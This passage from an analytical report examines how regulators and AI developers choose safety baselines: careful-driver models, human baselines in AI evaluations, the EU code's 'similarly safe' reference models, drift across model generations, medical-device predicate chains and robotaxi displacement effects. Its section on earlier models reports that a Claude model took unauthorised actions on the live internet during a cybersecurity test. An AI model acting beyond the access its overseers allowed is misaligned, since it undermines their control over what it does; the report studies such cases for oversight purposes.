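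Regulators can use the same phrase, "careful and competent driver", and mean different drivers. Britain's driving-test agency has adapted the framework its examiners use for human candidates. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a stricter reading for automated lane-keeping systems. Under that reading, the driver is someone good enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners, which comes close to an expert baseline. A car could plausibly meet the British standard and fail the Dutch one.

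The UN's guidance may not close this gap. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records that in May 2026 Britain proposed that manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the concept of a careful human driver. A fuller version, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, allows manufacturers to use a reference driver, a list of behaviours or some combination, and doesn't presume that any of these is better. That makes sense while the methods are immature, but it lets the company seeking approval choose which careful human it will be compared with.

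### Turning an ideal driver into numbers

A reference driver is a simulated human whom engineers can put into the same situation as the automated car. The most important number is usually the response time. A car moving at speed *v*, whose driver responds after *t* seconds and then brakes at a constant deceleration *a*, stops after a distance of:

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) with firm braking of 7 m/s², a driver who responds in one second stops in about 28 metres, just in time if a child steps out 30 metres ahead. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds hits the child at about 29 km/h, and one who takes two seconds does so at about 46 km/h. A half-second difference in the modelled response time can therefore determine whether the ideal human has a collision, and so whether the automated car has to avoid one.

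In 2022 researchers at Waymo published a reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". People respond quickly to a car that suddenly brakes in front of them and slowly to one that drifts out of its lane, so no fixed response time would be fair to humans. The researchers used recordings of real crashes and near-crashes to estimate how response time depends on how quickly a situation departs from what the driver expected. They added a model of how people brake and swerve, and left out the effects of alcohol, fatigue and glances away from the road.

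They then reconstructed fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo was operating, and simulated them with either NIEON or Waymo's system replacing the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. NIEON prevented 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's system prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%.

NIEON scored high partly because the researchers selected fatal crashes, none of which the original drivers had prevented. Even another average driver would have avoided some of them. This selection matters less when comparing NIEON with Waymo's car, since both faced the same crashes, but the car avoided only one more crash in every eight than NIEON did. The study suggests that the car can respond better than an attentive human in such emergencies, but it doesn't show how often either would get into one.

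NIEON also covers only part of what "careful" means. It models how a driver responds once a conflict has begun, but a careful driver avoids many conflicts by slowing down beside a row of parked cars or staying well back from a swerving van. In one respect, NIEON sets a standard no real driver meets, since nobody keeps their eyes on every developing conflict. The British department says only that an ideal driver of this kind may resemble a careful and competent one "under some definitions".

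### Why use a human baseline at all?

One argument for a human baseline is that society already tolerates the risk people pose. It would be strange to accept human drivers but ban a machine that is no more dangerous. If the machine is safer, delaying it leads to avoidable deaths. The comparison is also easy to explain, and police, insurers and hospitals already collect data on how people perform.

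The argument from tolerance supports the unimpaired driver as a baseline better than the average driver. Drunk driving is a crime, so society has hardly agreed to accept the risk it adds to the average. The British government does not accept the remaining risk either, since it aims to cut deaths and serious injuries on the roads by 65% by 2035. In the invented example above, replacing every driver with a machine as safe as a sober, attentive human would reduce crashes by only 31%.

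The average driver is easier to measure, which favours using it as the baseline. The more defensible the human chosen, the harder the baseline is to observe, and the NIEON driver exists only in simulation. A regulator who wants both a morally respectable baseline and a well-measured one may have to use an average rate from crash records alongside a model or test for the careful driver.

The case against a human baseline starts with Lee and colleagues' point that nobody certified the existing process. Learners pass a driving test, but no authority ever approved a nation's drivers as a system and stated how many deaths it considered safe. The same is true of most clinicians' decisions and most office work.

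Machines also make different mistakes from people. The British department lists advantages of machines, such as never getting tired or drunk, and cites human error as a contributor to 88% of recorded collisions in 2020. Automated cars would not necessarily prevent 88% of collisions, because they will add errors of their own. The department expects different risks, especially where automated and human-driven vehicles share the road. China's standard includes electric bicycles in its test scenarios. One of its drafters described this to Tang (2026), in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*, as an adaptation to Chinese traffic. A test limited to situations where humans often fail could miss those that are hard for a machine.

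Another difference is that copies of the same software can fail together. If 10,000 cars each have a one in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake on any given day, they average one mistake a day. If human drivers make these mistakes independently, ten or more will happen on the same day about once in 25,000 years. If the cars instead run identical software with a fault that affects all of them on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, the average is still one mistake a day, but all 10,000 happen at once, and the hospitals could not cope. Comparing average rates makes the two fleets look equally safe. French tramway engineers already avoid this error by assessing separately any accident that hurts many people.

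Shared faults also weaken the evidence from testing. The software fleet just described has a 90% chance of a perfect record over its first three years. In a milder case, let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of any two cars. A fleet of *n* cars then provides only as much information about its average error rate as this number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If 10,000 cars have a correlation of 0.01 with one another, they provide about as much information as 99 independent cars. An analyst who treats the 10,000 cars as independent will report a confidence interval about ten times too narrow.

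Identical software also has an advantage over human drivers, because a maker that finds a fault can correct it in every car, while each human has to learn separately. But this helps only after someone has noticed the fault, and possibly after it has affected the whole fleet.

A human baseline is still useful, because average harm matters and a machine that is less safe than an appropriate human is hard to defend. But a regulator who uses a human baseline needs a separate check for failures that would affect many copies of the machine at once.

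### Human baselines in AI evaluations

Developers of general-purpose AI models have less data on human performance than driving regulators do. There are no national records of how often people give dangerous chemistry advice or write insecure code, so researchers usually recruit people and give them the same test as the model. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 such baselines and concluded that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support reliable comparisons, including many claims of "superhuman" performance.

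Researchers often recruit whoever is convenient, such as colleagues or online workers, without deciding which population these people should represent. Samples are often small, and many studies report a human average without its uncertainty. Suppose five nurses take a triage test and score 60% on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the average score of nurses in general runs from about 41% to 79%. A model that scores 70% did better than these five nurses on average, but it may not do better than nurses in general, because 70% is within that interval.

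The humans may also be tested under different conditions from the AI. They may see only a sample of the questions, get less time or different instructions, or lack the tools they would use at work. A tired volunteer with nothing to gain from a good score is a weak baseline, just as a distracted driver is.

Wei and colleagues recommend that researchers first define the population of interest and then recruit enough people to represent it. Humans and models should answer the same questions under comparable conditions, with the same scoring, and researchers should control for how much effort the humans make. Researchers should also publish the uncertainty in their results and describe who took part. Their checklist covers the process from designing the baseline to documenting it.

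*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, has similar requirements. Developers should report how many people took part in the human test, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, and any important differences between the human test and the AI one. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and provide another point of reference, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgment.

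Such disclosure is especially useful because developers don't always benefit from comparison with the same kind of human. A supplier who wants to show that a triage model can replace nurses benefits from comparing it with weak nurses. But if a developer wants to show that a model helps would-be poisoners no more than a human adviser would, it benefits from choosing a brilliant chemist as the adviser, because the model then seems to add little.

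## What happens when each model is compared with the one before it?

A developer that finds nurses and chemists hard to recruit can compare its new model with its previous one instead. The old model is still on the company's servers, so the company can repeat any test on it for the cost of running it. The old model does the same task for the same kind of user, and the company has records of its failures. If the old model has a good safety record and the new one is no more dangerous, testing everything again seems wasteful.

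The comparison also needs fewer cases, because both models can work through the same ones. Errors that they share cancel out, and only the cases on which they differ add noise. Let *b* be the share of cases that only the new model gets wrong, and *c* the share that only the old one gets wrong. The difference in error rates is *b* − *c*, its variance is roughly (*b* + *c*)/*n*, and the earlier formula for the size of a trial becomes:

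*n* = (*z*_α + *z*_β)² × (*b* + *c*) / *M*²

The triage trial needed 1.05 million cases per arm, with 20 serious errors per 10,000 cases in both arms and a 10% margin. If two models share 15 of those 20 errors, each makes 5 errors per 10,000 cases that the other does not (*b* and *c*), and it is enough to run both models on the same set of about 260,000 cases.

Errors that both models make cancel out in the comparison, but they still hurt people. If both models advise sending home women with unusual heart attack symptoms, the comparison shows no difference between them and the new model passes.

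### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign voluntarily as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act, contains a detailed rule of this kind. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most capable models, lets a developer skip some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The developer judges this separately for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of human control over a model, so a model may qualify for one risk but not another.

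Appendix 2 of the chapter has three conditions for the reference model:

- Past acceptance: the model was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or its developer has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models.
- Visibility: the developer making the comparison knows enough about the reference model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for a developer's own models. For anyone else's, the developer needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters.
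- No contrary evidence: there are no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three more:

- No new route to harm: the developer has looked for risks and does not foresee a materially different scenario in which the harm could occur.
- No higher scores: on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
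- No other known difference: nothing known about the new model's capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and there is no other reason to think it is higher.

The developer must also include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, such as measurement error or missing information about the reference model. This margin makes the test stricter, unlike the margin in a non-inferiority trial. The code gives no figure for the margin or for a "minor" increase. The developer sets both and has to justify to the AI Office how its model meets the conditions.

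The condition on scores makes this test narrower than most claims of "no less safe", because a developer cannot obtain the status for a much more capable model by giving it much better safeguards. The rule is therefore mainly useful for smaller, cheaper or lightly revised models.

A model with the status escapes these duties:

- evaluation by independent outsiders before release
- free access for outside evaluators after release
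- publication of a summary of the model's safety report
- an updated report to the AI Office every six months, provided the model has the status for every risk the developer has identified

The developer still has to assess the model and report to the AI Office. The main requirement it can skip is outside scrutiny, which is awkward because outside evaluators are the people most likely to notice that two models are less similar than their developer believes.

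If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one that the newer model qualifies against, or to carry out all the duties it skipped. The newer model doesn't have to leave the market in the meantime, but its risks must remain acceptable. Anthropic published system cards for four major Claude releases between 24 July and 9 November 2026. At that pace, a model could be obsolete within the six months, before its developer had to finish assessing it.

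The code is even more lenient about older models. The experts who chaired the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then on the EU market. All three therefore meet the condition of past acceptance, although nobody had assessed them under the code. They became acceptable baselines by default because developers had released them by July 2025. This matters mainly for small, cheap models that have only now caught up with the three, since the most capable models of late 2026 would score far too high to be "similar" to any of them. The code sets no date after which the older models stop counting.

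### How Anthropic uses its earlier models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, describes the model's capabilities and safety tests. It shows how a comparison with an earlier model can replace some testing. The company judged that Opus 5 did not go beyond Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time, in ways that mattered for chemical and biological weapons. It therefore ran only automated tests and left out red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model, and uplift trials, which measure how much better people do a dangerous task with the model than without it.

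Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better on the automated tests overall. On a test of virology questions with images, for example, it scored 0.59 against 0.56 for Mythos 5. The finding that Mythos 5 was still stronger rested partly on a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a protein-design campaign and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 ran twice, delivering 17 unranked designs the first time and nothing the second, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

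Three runs are not much evidence, and Anthropic acknowledges that it has not repeated the experiment at scale. It also acknowledges that automated tests may miss improvements in general research ability that trials with people are better able to detect. Anthropic thus used its conclusion to justify skipping the trials that could best have checked that conclusion. The decision may still have been right, since Anthropic kept strong safeguards on Opus 5 and thought the trials were unlikely to change its assessment. But a developer applying the EU code to the same results would have to explain why a higher virology score was either within the margin of error or immaterial.

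Anthropic makes a similar comparison on an index that combines many capability benchmarks. Opus 5 scored 162.1 (95% confidence interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4). The company calls the two "statistically indistinguishable", which is true but doesn't establish that they are equally capable, for the reason Altman and Bland gave about small medical trials. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the interval for Opus 5's lead runs from about −5 to +7 points. Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, scored 130 on the same index, so Anthropic's models gained about 32 points in 25 months. At that rate, the data are consistent with Opus 5 being more than five months of progress ahead of Mythos 5.

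"The previous model" can also mean different models. One benchmark in the Opus 5 card measures whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits, which is about fifty times the 2 produced by Opus 4.8, the model it replaced, but a quarter fewer than the 132 produced by Mythos 5, the company's best model. Likewise, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes its alignment risk, the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions, as very low "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Because Sonnet 5 did not advance the company's capability frontier, it looks unremarkable next to the larger models, even though it looks riskier than earlier Sonnets.

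More recent cards continue the practice. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports that the model "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological tests and had not improved on several weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for novel weapons. It handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but did worse on those about surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic considers the two models broadly comparable on its standard safeguard tests. Ziosi and colleagues found that the industry has no agreed way to decide whether such a mixture of gains and losses leaves a model safer overall.

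Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. In one biological exercise, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes these figures from the system card and agrees with Anthropic that the model does not cross the threshold for novel weapons. He considers the results a modest improvement overall, but complains that nobody knows how high a score would have crossed the threshold. "The frog continues to boil," he writes, and he doubts that the method will catch a decisive change in advance.

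According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models are cheaper and up to 30% faster than the previous ones. People may therefore use them more, and a comparison of risk per use would leave out any such increase.

### When the earlier model turns out to be riskier

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed the alignment risk of Claude Mythos Preview. By June, Anthropic had rated the risk from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "very low" too. In July, it found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and had no more worrying alignment properties, so it did not consider the risk any higher than in those earlier assessments. Its rating of Opus 5 thus depended on two earlier ratings as well as new tests.

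Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a cybersecurity test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and removed its cyber safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute reported the test on 4 August. Later that month Anthropic raised its overall rating for alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It repeated the higher rating in its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and attributed it to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

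According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen conversations for dangerous content. It retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who certified a newer model as no worse than an older one during those eleven months would have used a baseline that was less safe than it seemed.

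Anthropic's periodic risk reports cover all its models together, which makes it easier to correct such errors in all of them at once. But Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) still relies partly on past models. It supports the view that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely with four claims, one of which is that experience with the company's earlier models suggests so. The company lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If that happened, a good record among older models would offer little reassurance about the next one.

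### How small losses add up

Suppose a regulator allows each new triage model to make 10% more serious errors than the one before it. If the original has an error rate of *R*₀ and every successor uses the whole allowance, the rate after *k* generations is:

*R*ₖ = *R*₀ × 1.1ᵏ

If each model's risk is 10% higher than its predecessor's, the risk more than doubles after eight generations, because 1.1⁸ is 2.14. This is baseline drift, the build-up of small permitted losses when each approved system becomes the baseline for the next. If the original model made 15 serious errors per 10,000 cases, as in the earlier example, the fourth successor would make almost 22, which was the limit for passing against clinicians. The fifth would make 24 and fail against clinicians but pass against its predecessor. The eighth would make 32.

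The calculation gives the maximum drift the rule permits, and actual drift is likely to be slower. A model whose true error rate is exactly at the limit has only a 2.5% chance of passing a properly run trial, so eight such models are very unlikely to pass in a row. Smaller losses of safety are much easier to miss. A trial with a 90% chance of passing an equally safe model has about a 62% chance of passing one that is 3% worse. Eight such steps raise the risk by 27%.

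Cheap testing makes drift more likely if the supplier can keep trying. A supplier that slightly adjusts its model after each failure and submits up to 20 versions has about a 40% chance of passing at least once, even if every version is exactly at the limit. Medical researchers can rarely afford 20 trials of nearly the same drug, but a software company can run 20 automated tests in an afternoon.

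Drift doesn't require quality to decline, either. A model may refuse dangerous requests as reliably as its predecessor and still be more dangerous, because it can do more damage when a refusal fails. In frontier AI, where capabilities keep rising, drift is more likely to happen this way than through declining quality.

Drug researchers call the same process biocreep. Suppose drug B is slightly worse than drug A but within the margin, and later trials compare drug C with B, then D with C. Eventually a company could win approval for a drug no better than a placebo. *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated series of trials to find out when this happens. The simulations varied how good the new drugs were, how researchers chose the comparator, how they estimated its effect, and whether that effect changed from one trial to the next.

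Biocreep was rare in the simulations, except when the comparator's effect changed between trials. For example, an antibiotic that worked well against placebo 20 years ago may work poorly now because bacteria have become resistant. A new drug that matches it today may therefore work poorly too, despite the antibiotic's good results in the old trials.

These results are mildly reassuring for AI, because they suggest that a sensible margin and an honest statistical test prevent most drift. But AI models are especially prone to the exception, because people who want to misuse a model learn how to get round its safeguards and share the methods. A reference model may therefore be less safe in its second year than when the developer assessed it, and a new model that performs equally well against today's attacks may be less safe than the developer originally accepted. Anyone using an old model as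 a baseline needs to test it again under present conditions and to ask whether it is still safe enough.

### Predicate chains in medical devices

American medical device law has produced long chains of comparisons. Since 1976, makers of most moderate-risk devices have been able to get FDA clearance by showing "substantial equivalence" to a legally marketed device, known as the predicate. The predicate may have reached the market the same way. Makers often don't need to run a clinical trial.

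In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the ancestors of the ASR XL, an artificial hip whose metal ball moves in a metal cup. The FDA had cleared it without a clinical trial of its safety. They found dozens of earlier devices, going back more than five decades to metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had since largely abandoned. The manufacturer, DePuy, recalled the ASR XL in 2010, after British registry data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

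Unlike the arithmetic of drift, this history involved no numerical margin that the makers could use up at each step. They combined features from different earlier devices, so each feature had a precedent but the combination was new. Comparing a device feature by feature with several predicates can therefore miss how the features work together. An AI developer would have the same problem if it compared a new model's capabilities with those of one old model and its safeguards with those of another.

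A recalled device can also remain available as a predicate. US law bars a device from serving as a predicate if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded, but a voluntary recall by the manufacturer doesn't disqualify it. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) found that devices were more than six times as likely to undergo the most serious class of recall if their predicates had undergone one. Part of this association may exist because some kinds of device are more dangerous than others. Even so, a predicate's recall seems a good reason to examine its descendants more closely.

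AI medical devices already form chains of predicates. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*, studied devices cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third had an immediate predicate that did not use AI or machine learning. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain, so a program that detects one condition might have an ancestor that does something quite different with the image. The researchers considered this a safety concern, although they found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI component.

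This weakens the main argument for using the previous model, which is that it does the same job. A test of an old program's image quality is weak evidence about whether its AI successor misses tumours. The comparison probably works best for successive versions of the same product.

Under a 2022 law and guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the maker of an AI device can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. Other significant changes still need a new application.

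Two features of this arrangement limit drift. First, the assessment of effects should compare each changed version with the device as it was before any of the changes, and should also consider the combined effect of all the changes. Second, another maker that wants to use the device as a predicate must compare its own device with the version the FDA originally authorised, not one updated later under the plan.

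### Remedies for drift

The FDA's rule for these plans uses a fixed anchor. Applied to triage, it would limit every future model to 16.5 errors per 10,000, which is 10% above the original 15, however many versions came in between. This remedy suits software because a developer can store an old model unchanged and run it again years later, but the tests may not stay useful that long. Anthropic used to rely on a set of research tasks to show that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, but Opus 5 exceeds the highest human thresholds on all but two of them, and the company no longer bases its conclusions on them.

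A fixed baseline also shows changes that are hard to see when each model is compared only with the one before it. On Anthropic's capability index, Opus 5 is less than one point above Mythos 5 but about 32 points above Sonnet 3.5. A regulator who saw only the smaller figure would have little idea how much more capable the models had become since Sonnet 3.5.

The weakness of an anchor is that it stays still when safety improves. If the third triage model cut the error rate to 5 per 10,000, a rule based only on the original would let the fourth raise it to 16.5 again. The regulator can prevent this by also comparing each model with its predecessor. (A later section considers rules that combine baselines, including those with an absolute ceiling.)

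Another approach is to set a cumulative margin and divide it among the generations. To keep the total increase over eight generations to 10%, each could be at most 1.2% worse than the last, since 1.012⁸ is about 1.10. But cutting the margin from 10% to 1.2% makes the trial about 70 times larger, raising the earlier figure of 1.05 million cases per arm to more than 70 million.

Keeping a running total of the measured differences doesn't solve this problem, because the errors in the comparisons accumulate. If eight independent comparisons have the same standard error, the standard error of their sum is about 2.8 (√8) times as large. Testing the eighth model directly against the original, with the whole 10% as the margin, takes less work and is more accurate. In practice, a cumulative margin works best as a limit on the total distance from a fixed anchor.

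European railway law, by contrast, lets a railway company show that a risk is acceptable by comparison with a reference system only if that system would still qualify for approval in the country where the company plans the change. Under Commission Implementing Regulation 402/2013, the reference system must also have proved acceptably safe in use, have similar functions and interfaces to the new system, and operate under similar conditions in a similar environment. If the new system differs from the reference, the company has to show that the new system is at least as safe.

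This rule would have prevented anyone from relying on hip designs that surgeons had abandoned. It also deals with rising standards, because an old train that no authority would approve today cannot justify a new one. But the rule needs a test of acceptability other than resemblance to an earlier system. Otherwise, the reference system could qualify just by resembling its own predecessor, and so on down the chain. Railway companies have two such tests, since they can also justify a system by showing that it follows recognised codes of practice or by estimating its risks explicitly.

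AI developers would have trouble meeting the requirement that a baseline have a record in use. French tramway engineers want at least two years of good service from a reference system, while Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, whose system card was three weeks old. A company wanting a baseline with a real track record would have to go back several generations, to models much less capable than the one it was releasing.

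The EU code of practice has a looser version of the railway rule, under which a model cannot serve as a reference if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The railway rule checks the reference only when a company proposes a change, but the code's six-month rule goes further by also covering models that developers have already released based on a comparison. US device law has no equivalent, so a hip implant does not automatically lose its clearance when its predicate fails.

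The code may also prevent a "similarly safe" model from serving as the reference for another. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full risk assessment. The six-month rule treats the work skipped for a "similarly safe" model as an unfinished part of that assessment, which implies that the model hasn't completed it. This isn't explicit in the code, and it would help if the AI Office confirmed it. If such models can serve as references, the "minor increases" in capability that the code lets developers disregard could accumulate from one release to the next.

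## What if the baseline is the world without the deployment?

A comparison with clinicians, careful drivers or an earlier model shows whether a new system does the same job more safely, but not how much more often people will use the system once it is available, or what they would have done without it. A cheap driverless taxi attracts people who would have taken an ordinary taxi, but also people who would have caught a bus or stayed at home. Total harm can therefore rise even if harm per taxi ride falls.

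The no-deployment baseline includes these changes. An analyst divides the uses of the new system into groups, according to what people would otherwise have done, and adds up the change in harm for each group:

Change in total harm = Σ *n*ⱼ × (*r* − *r*ⱼ)

Here *r* is the harm per use of the new system, *n*ⱼ is the number of uses that replace alternative *j*, and *r*ⱼ is the harm per use of that alternative. Doing nothing is one of the alternatives. Its harm is close to zero for someone who skips a trip to the shops, but may be high for someone who goes without medical treatment. Comparing the system only with the incumbent process means assuming that every use replaces that process.

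### "No action" in cost-benefit analysis

Economists usually assess a regulation against a baseline of the world without it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2017) defines a baseline as "the best assessment of the world absent the proposed regulation or policy action", and calls this the "no action" baseline. Circular A-4, the White House's general guidance for federal agencies, has a similar definition. In an executive order in early 2025, the president told the White House budget office to revoke a 2023 revision of the circular and reinstate the 2003 version.

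If the action is approving an AI system, "no action" means refusing it. The analyst then has to forecast what would happen after a refusal, which may differ from what is happening today. For example, if a bus company is about to close its night routes, some people who now take the bus home will soon be driving, and the baseline should include their crashes. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires road safety to be better "than it would otherwise be", so applying it takes the same kind of forecast.

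### A robotaxi that replaces buses

Suppose, in an invented example, that a trip causes 10 units of harm by human-driven car, 1 by public transit and 4 by robotaxi. Compared with the human-driven car, the robotaxi is 60% safer. If a share *s* of its passengers would otherwise have taken transit and the rest would have gone by car, the average harm per trip without the robotaxi is:

10 × (1 − *s*) + 1 × *s* = 10 − 9*s*

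The deployment lowers total harm only if this is more than 4, so *s* must be less than two thirds. Each passenger who switches from a car saves 6 units of harm and each who switches from transit adds 3, so two passengers from transit cancel the saving from one who switches from a car.

Trips that nobody would have made without the robotaxi, which transport researchers call induced trips, each add the full 4 units of harm. If a fifth of robotaxi trips are induced, the deployment lowers harm only while fewer than 44% of all robotaxi trips replace transit trips.

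| What people would have done instead of 1,000 robotaxi trips | Harm without robotaxis | Harm with robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| 800 by car, 200 by transit | 8,200 | 4,000 |
| 200 by car, 800 by transit | 2,800 | 4,000 |
| 400 by car, 400 by transit, 200 not made | 4,400 | 4,000 |
| 300 by car, 500 by transit, 200 not made | 3,500 | 4,000 |

The example leaves out some effects that are hard to measure. A bus with one fewer passenger is just as likely to hit a cyclist, so a passenger who switches may prevent less than 1 unit of harm. If many passengers switch, the operator may cut the service and lead the remaining passengers to travel by car. Robotaxis also add to traffic, which can cause crashes between other vehicles.

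### What passengers would otherwise have used

The best evidence on displaced trips comes from ride-hailing services with human drivers, such as Uber and Lyft. Researchers at UC Davis studied 7,333 ride-hailing trips by 2,458 people in three California metropolitan regions between November 2018 and November 2019. About 47% of the trips replaced transit, carpooling, walking or cycling, and another 5.8% would not have happened without ride-hailing.

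If these shares applied to the invented robotaxi, and the remaining 47% of trips replaced human-driven cars, the average harm without it would be about 5.2 per trip, assuming carpooling, walking and cycling are as safe as transit. The robotaxi would still reduce harm, but by 23% instead of 60%. The 23% figure is probably slightly too low, since carpools and bicycles are generally more dangerous than buses.

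Robotaxi passengers may differ from the ride-hailing passengers of 2018, partly because many of them could now call an Uber instead. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026), a commercial data firm's analysis of emailed receipts, compares 268 Uber customers who started using Waymo's own app in late 2025 with 9,493 in the same areas who never used Waymo. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, average rides per person across Uber, Lyft and Waymo rose from 22.8 to 25.3 among the Waymo users and fell from 12.9 to 11.4 among the others. Uber trips fell 13–14% in both groups, so there is no sign that Waymo was replacing them.

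If the Waymo users' total had fallen in proportion to everyone else's, they would have averaged about 20 rides in 2026. By this comparison, about a fifth of their rides were additional. But these customers had chosen to try Waymo, perhaps because they had just sold a car or expected to go out more. They were also already unusually heavy users of Uber. Receipts can't show whether an additional ride replaced a bus trip, a drive in the customer's own car or an evening at home.

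Uber has told investors much the same. Its material states that Waymo's arrival in San Francisco "has grown the category overall", according to Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Means Way Mo Cars According to Uber Docs* (2026). Uber has an interest in convincing investors that Waymo isn't taking its customers, but the receipts are consistent with what it told them.

In a smaller study, *Real-World Simulations of Life with an Autonomous Vehicle Suggest Increased Mobility*, Harb, Walker and colleagues (2021) gave households a chauffeur to imitate owning a self-driving car. The households used every other means of travel less, and transit use fell most. This probably overstates the effect of a robotaxi service, because a private chauffeur is more tempting than a taxi with a fare.

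In *An Evaluation of the Valley Metro–Waymo Automated Vehicle RideChoice Mobility on Demand*, Stopher, Magassy and colleagues (2021) studied a six-month pilot near Phoenix, Arizona, for older people and people with disabilities. In a survey with 35 valid responses, 59% said they were taking more trips in the subsidised travel programme since Waymo joined it. The figure is weak evidence about ordinary customers, because the participants had volunteered, a safety operator rode in every car, and trips of any length cost only $3.

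The Phoenix pilot also shows a limit of counting only harm. Most of its participants had difficulty driving, walking or using transit. If one of them visits a friend for the first time in months, the trip adds a small risk of a crash, so a comparison based only on safety counts the trip as a loss. By that standard, banning travel would be ideal. A full cost-benefit analysis would also count the value of the visit.

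### Empty miles and "injuries avoided"

Almost half of robotaxis' mileage is driven without passengers, on the way to the next pickup or while waiting for one, according to Streetsblog California's *Why Robot Driverless Taxis Spend as Much Time Without Passengers* (2026). These empty miles only partly counteract the companies' safety claims, though the transport analyst David Zipper told the site that they "seem to counteract the safety claims". A robotaxi that drives two miles in total for every mile with a passenger has to be more than twice as safe per mile as the private car it replaces to be safer overall. If it replaces an ordinary taxi, which also spends much of its time empty, the two vehicles' empty miles largely cancel out.

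The same issue affects the most prominent claim about how many people robotaxis have protected. Waymo reports that over 270 million miles, up to the end of June 2026, at least 841 people avoided injuries they "otherwise would have sustained" in a crash. The company compares its cars with human drivers covering the same distance, so the figure estimates injuries avoided relative to no deployment only if people would otherwise have driven all 270 million miles.

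Suppose Waymo's cars injure people a fifth as often per mile as human drivers do. If they prevented 841 injuries compared with human drivers covering the same miles, then they caused about 210 injuries where human drivers would have caused 1,051. But without Waymo, people might have driven only half of those miles and replaced the rest with activities that injured no one. There would then have been about 526 injuries without Waymo, so the deployment would have prevented about 315. It would have increased injuries only if more than four fifths of its miles were additional, meaning that no one would otherwise have driven them. This threshold is lower when the safety advantage per mile is smaller. A robotaxi only 20% safer than a human driver would increase injuries if more than a fifth of its miles were additional.

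### Ride-hailing and road deaths

Uber and Lyft illustrate how a convenient service can increase road deaths by adding traffic without making each mile much safer. Many people expected ride-hailing to save lives by reducing drunk driving, according to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. But *The Cost of Convenience* (Barrios, Hochberg and Yi, 2023) found that ride-hailing's arrival in a city was associated with about 3% more road deaths. For scale, 3% of the 32,885 American road deaths in 2010 is almost 1,000.

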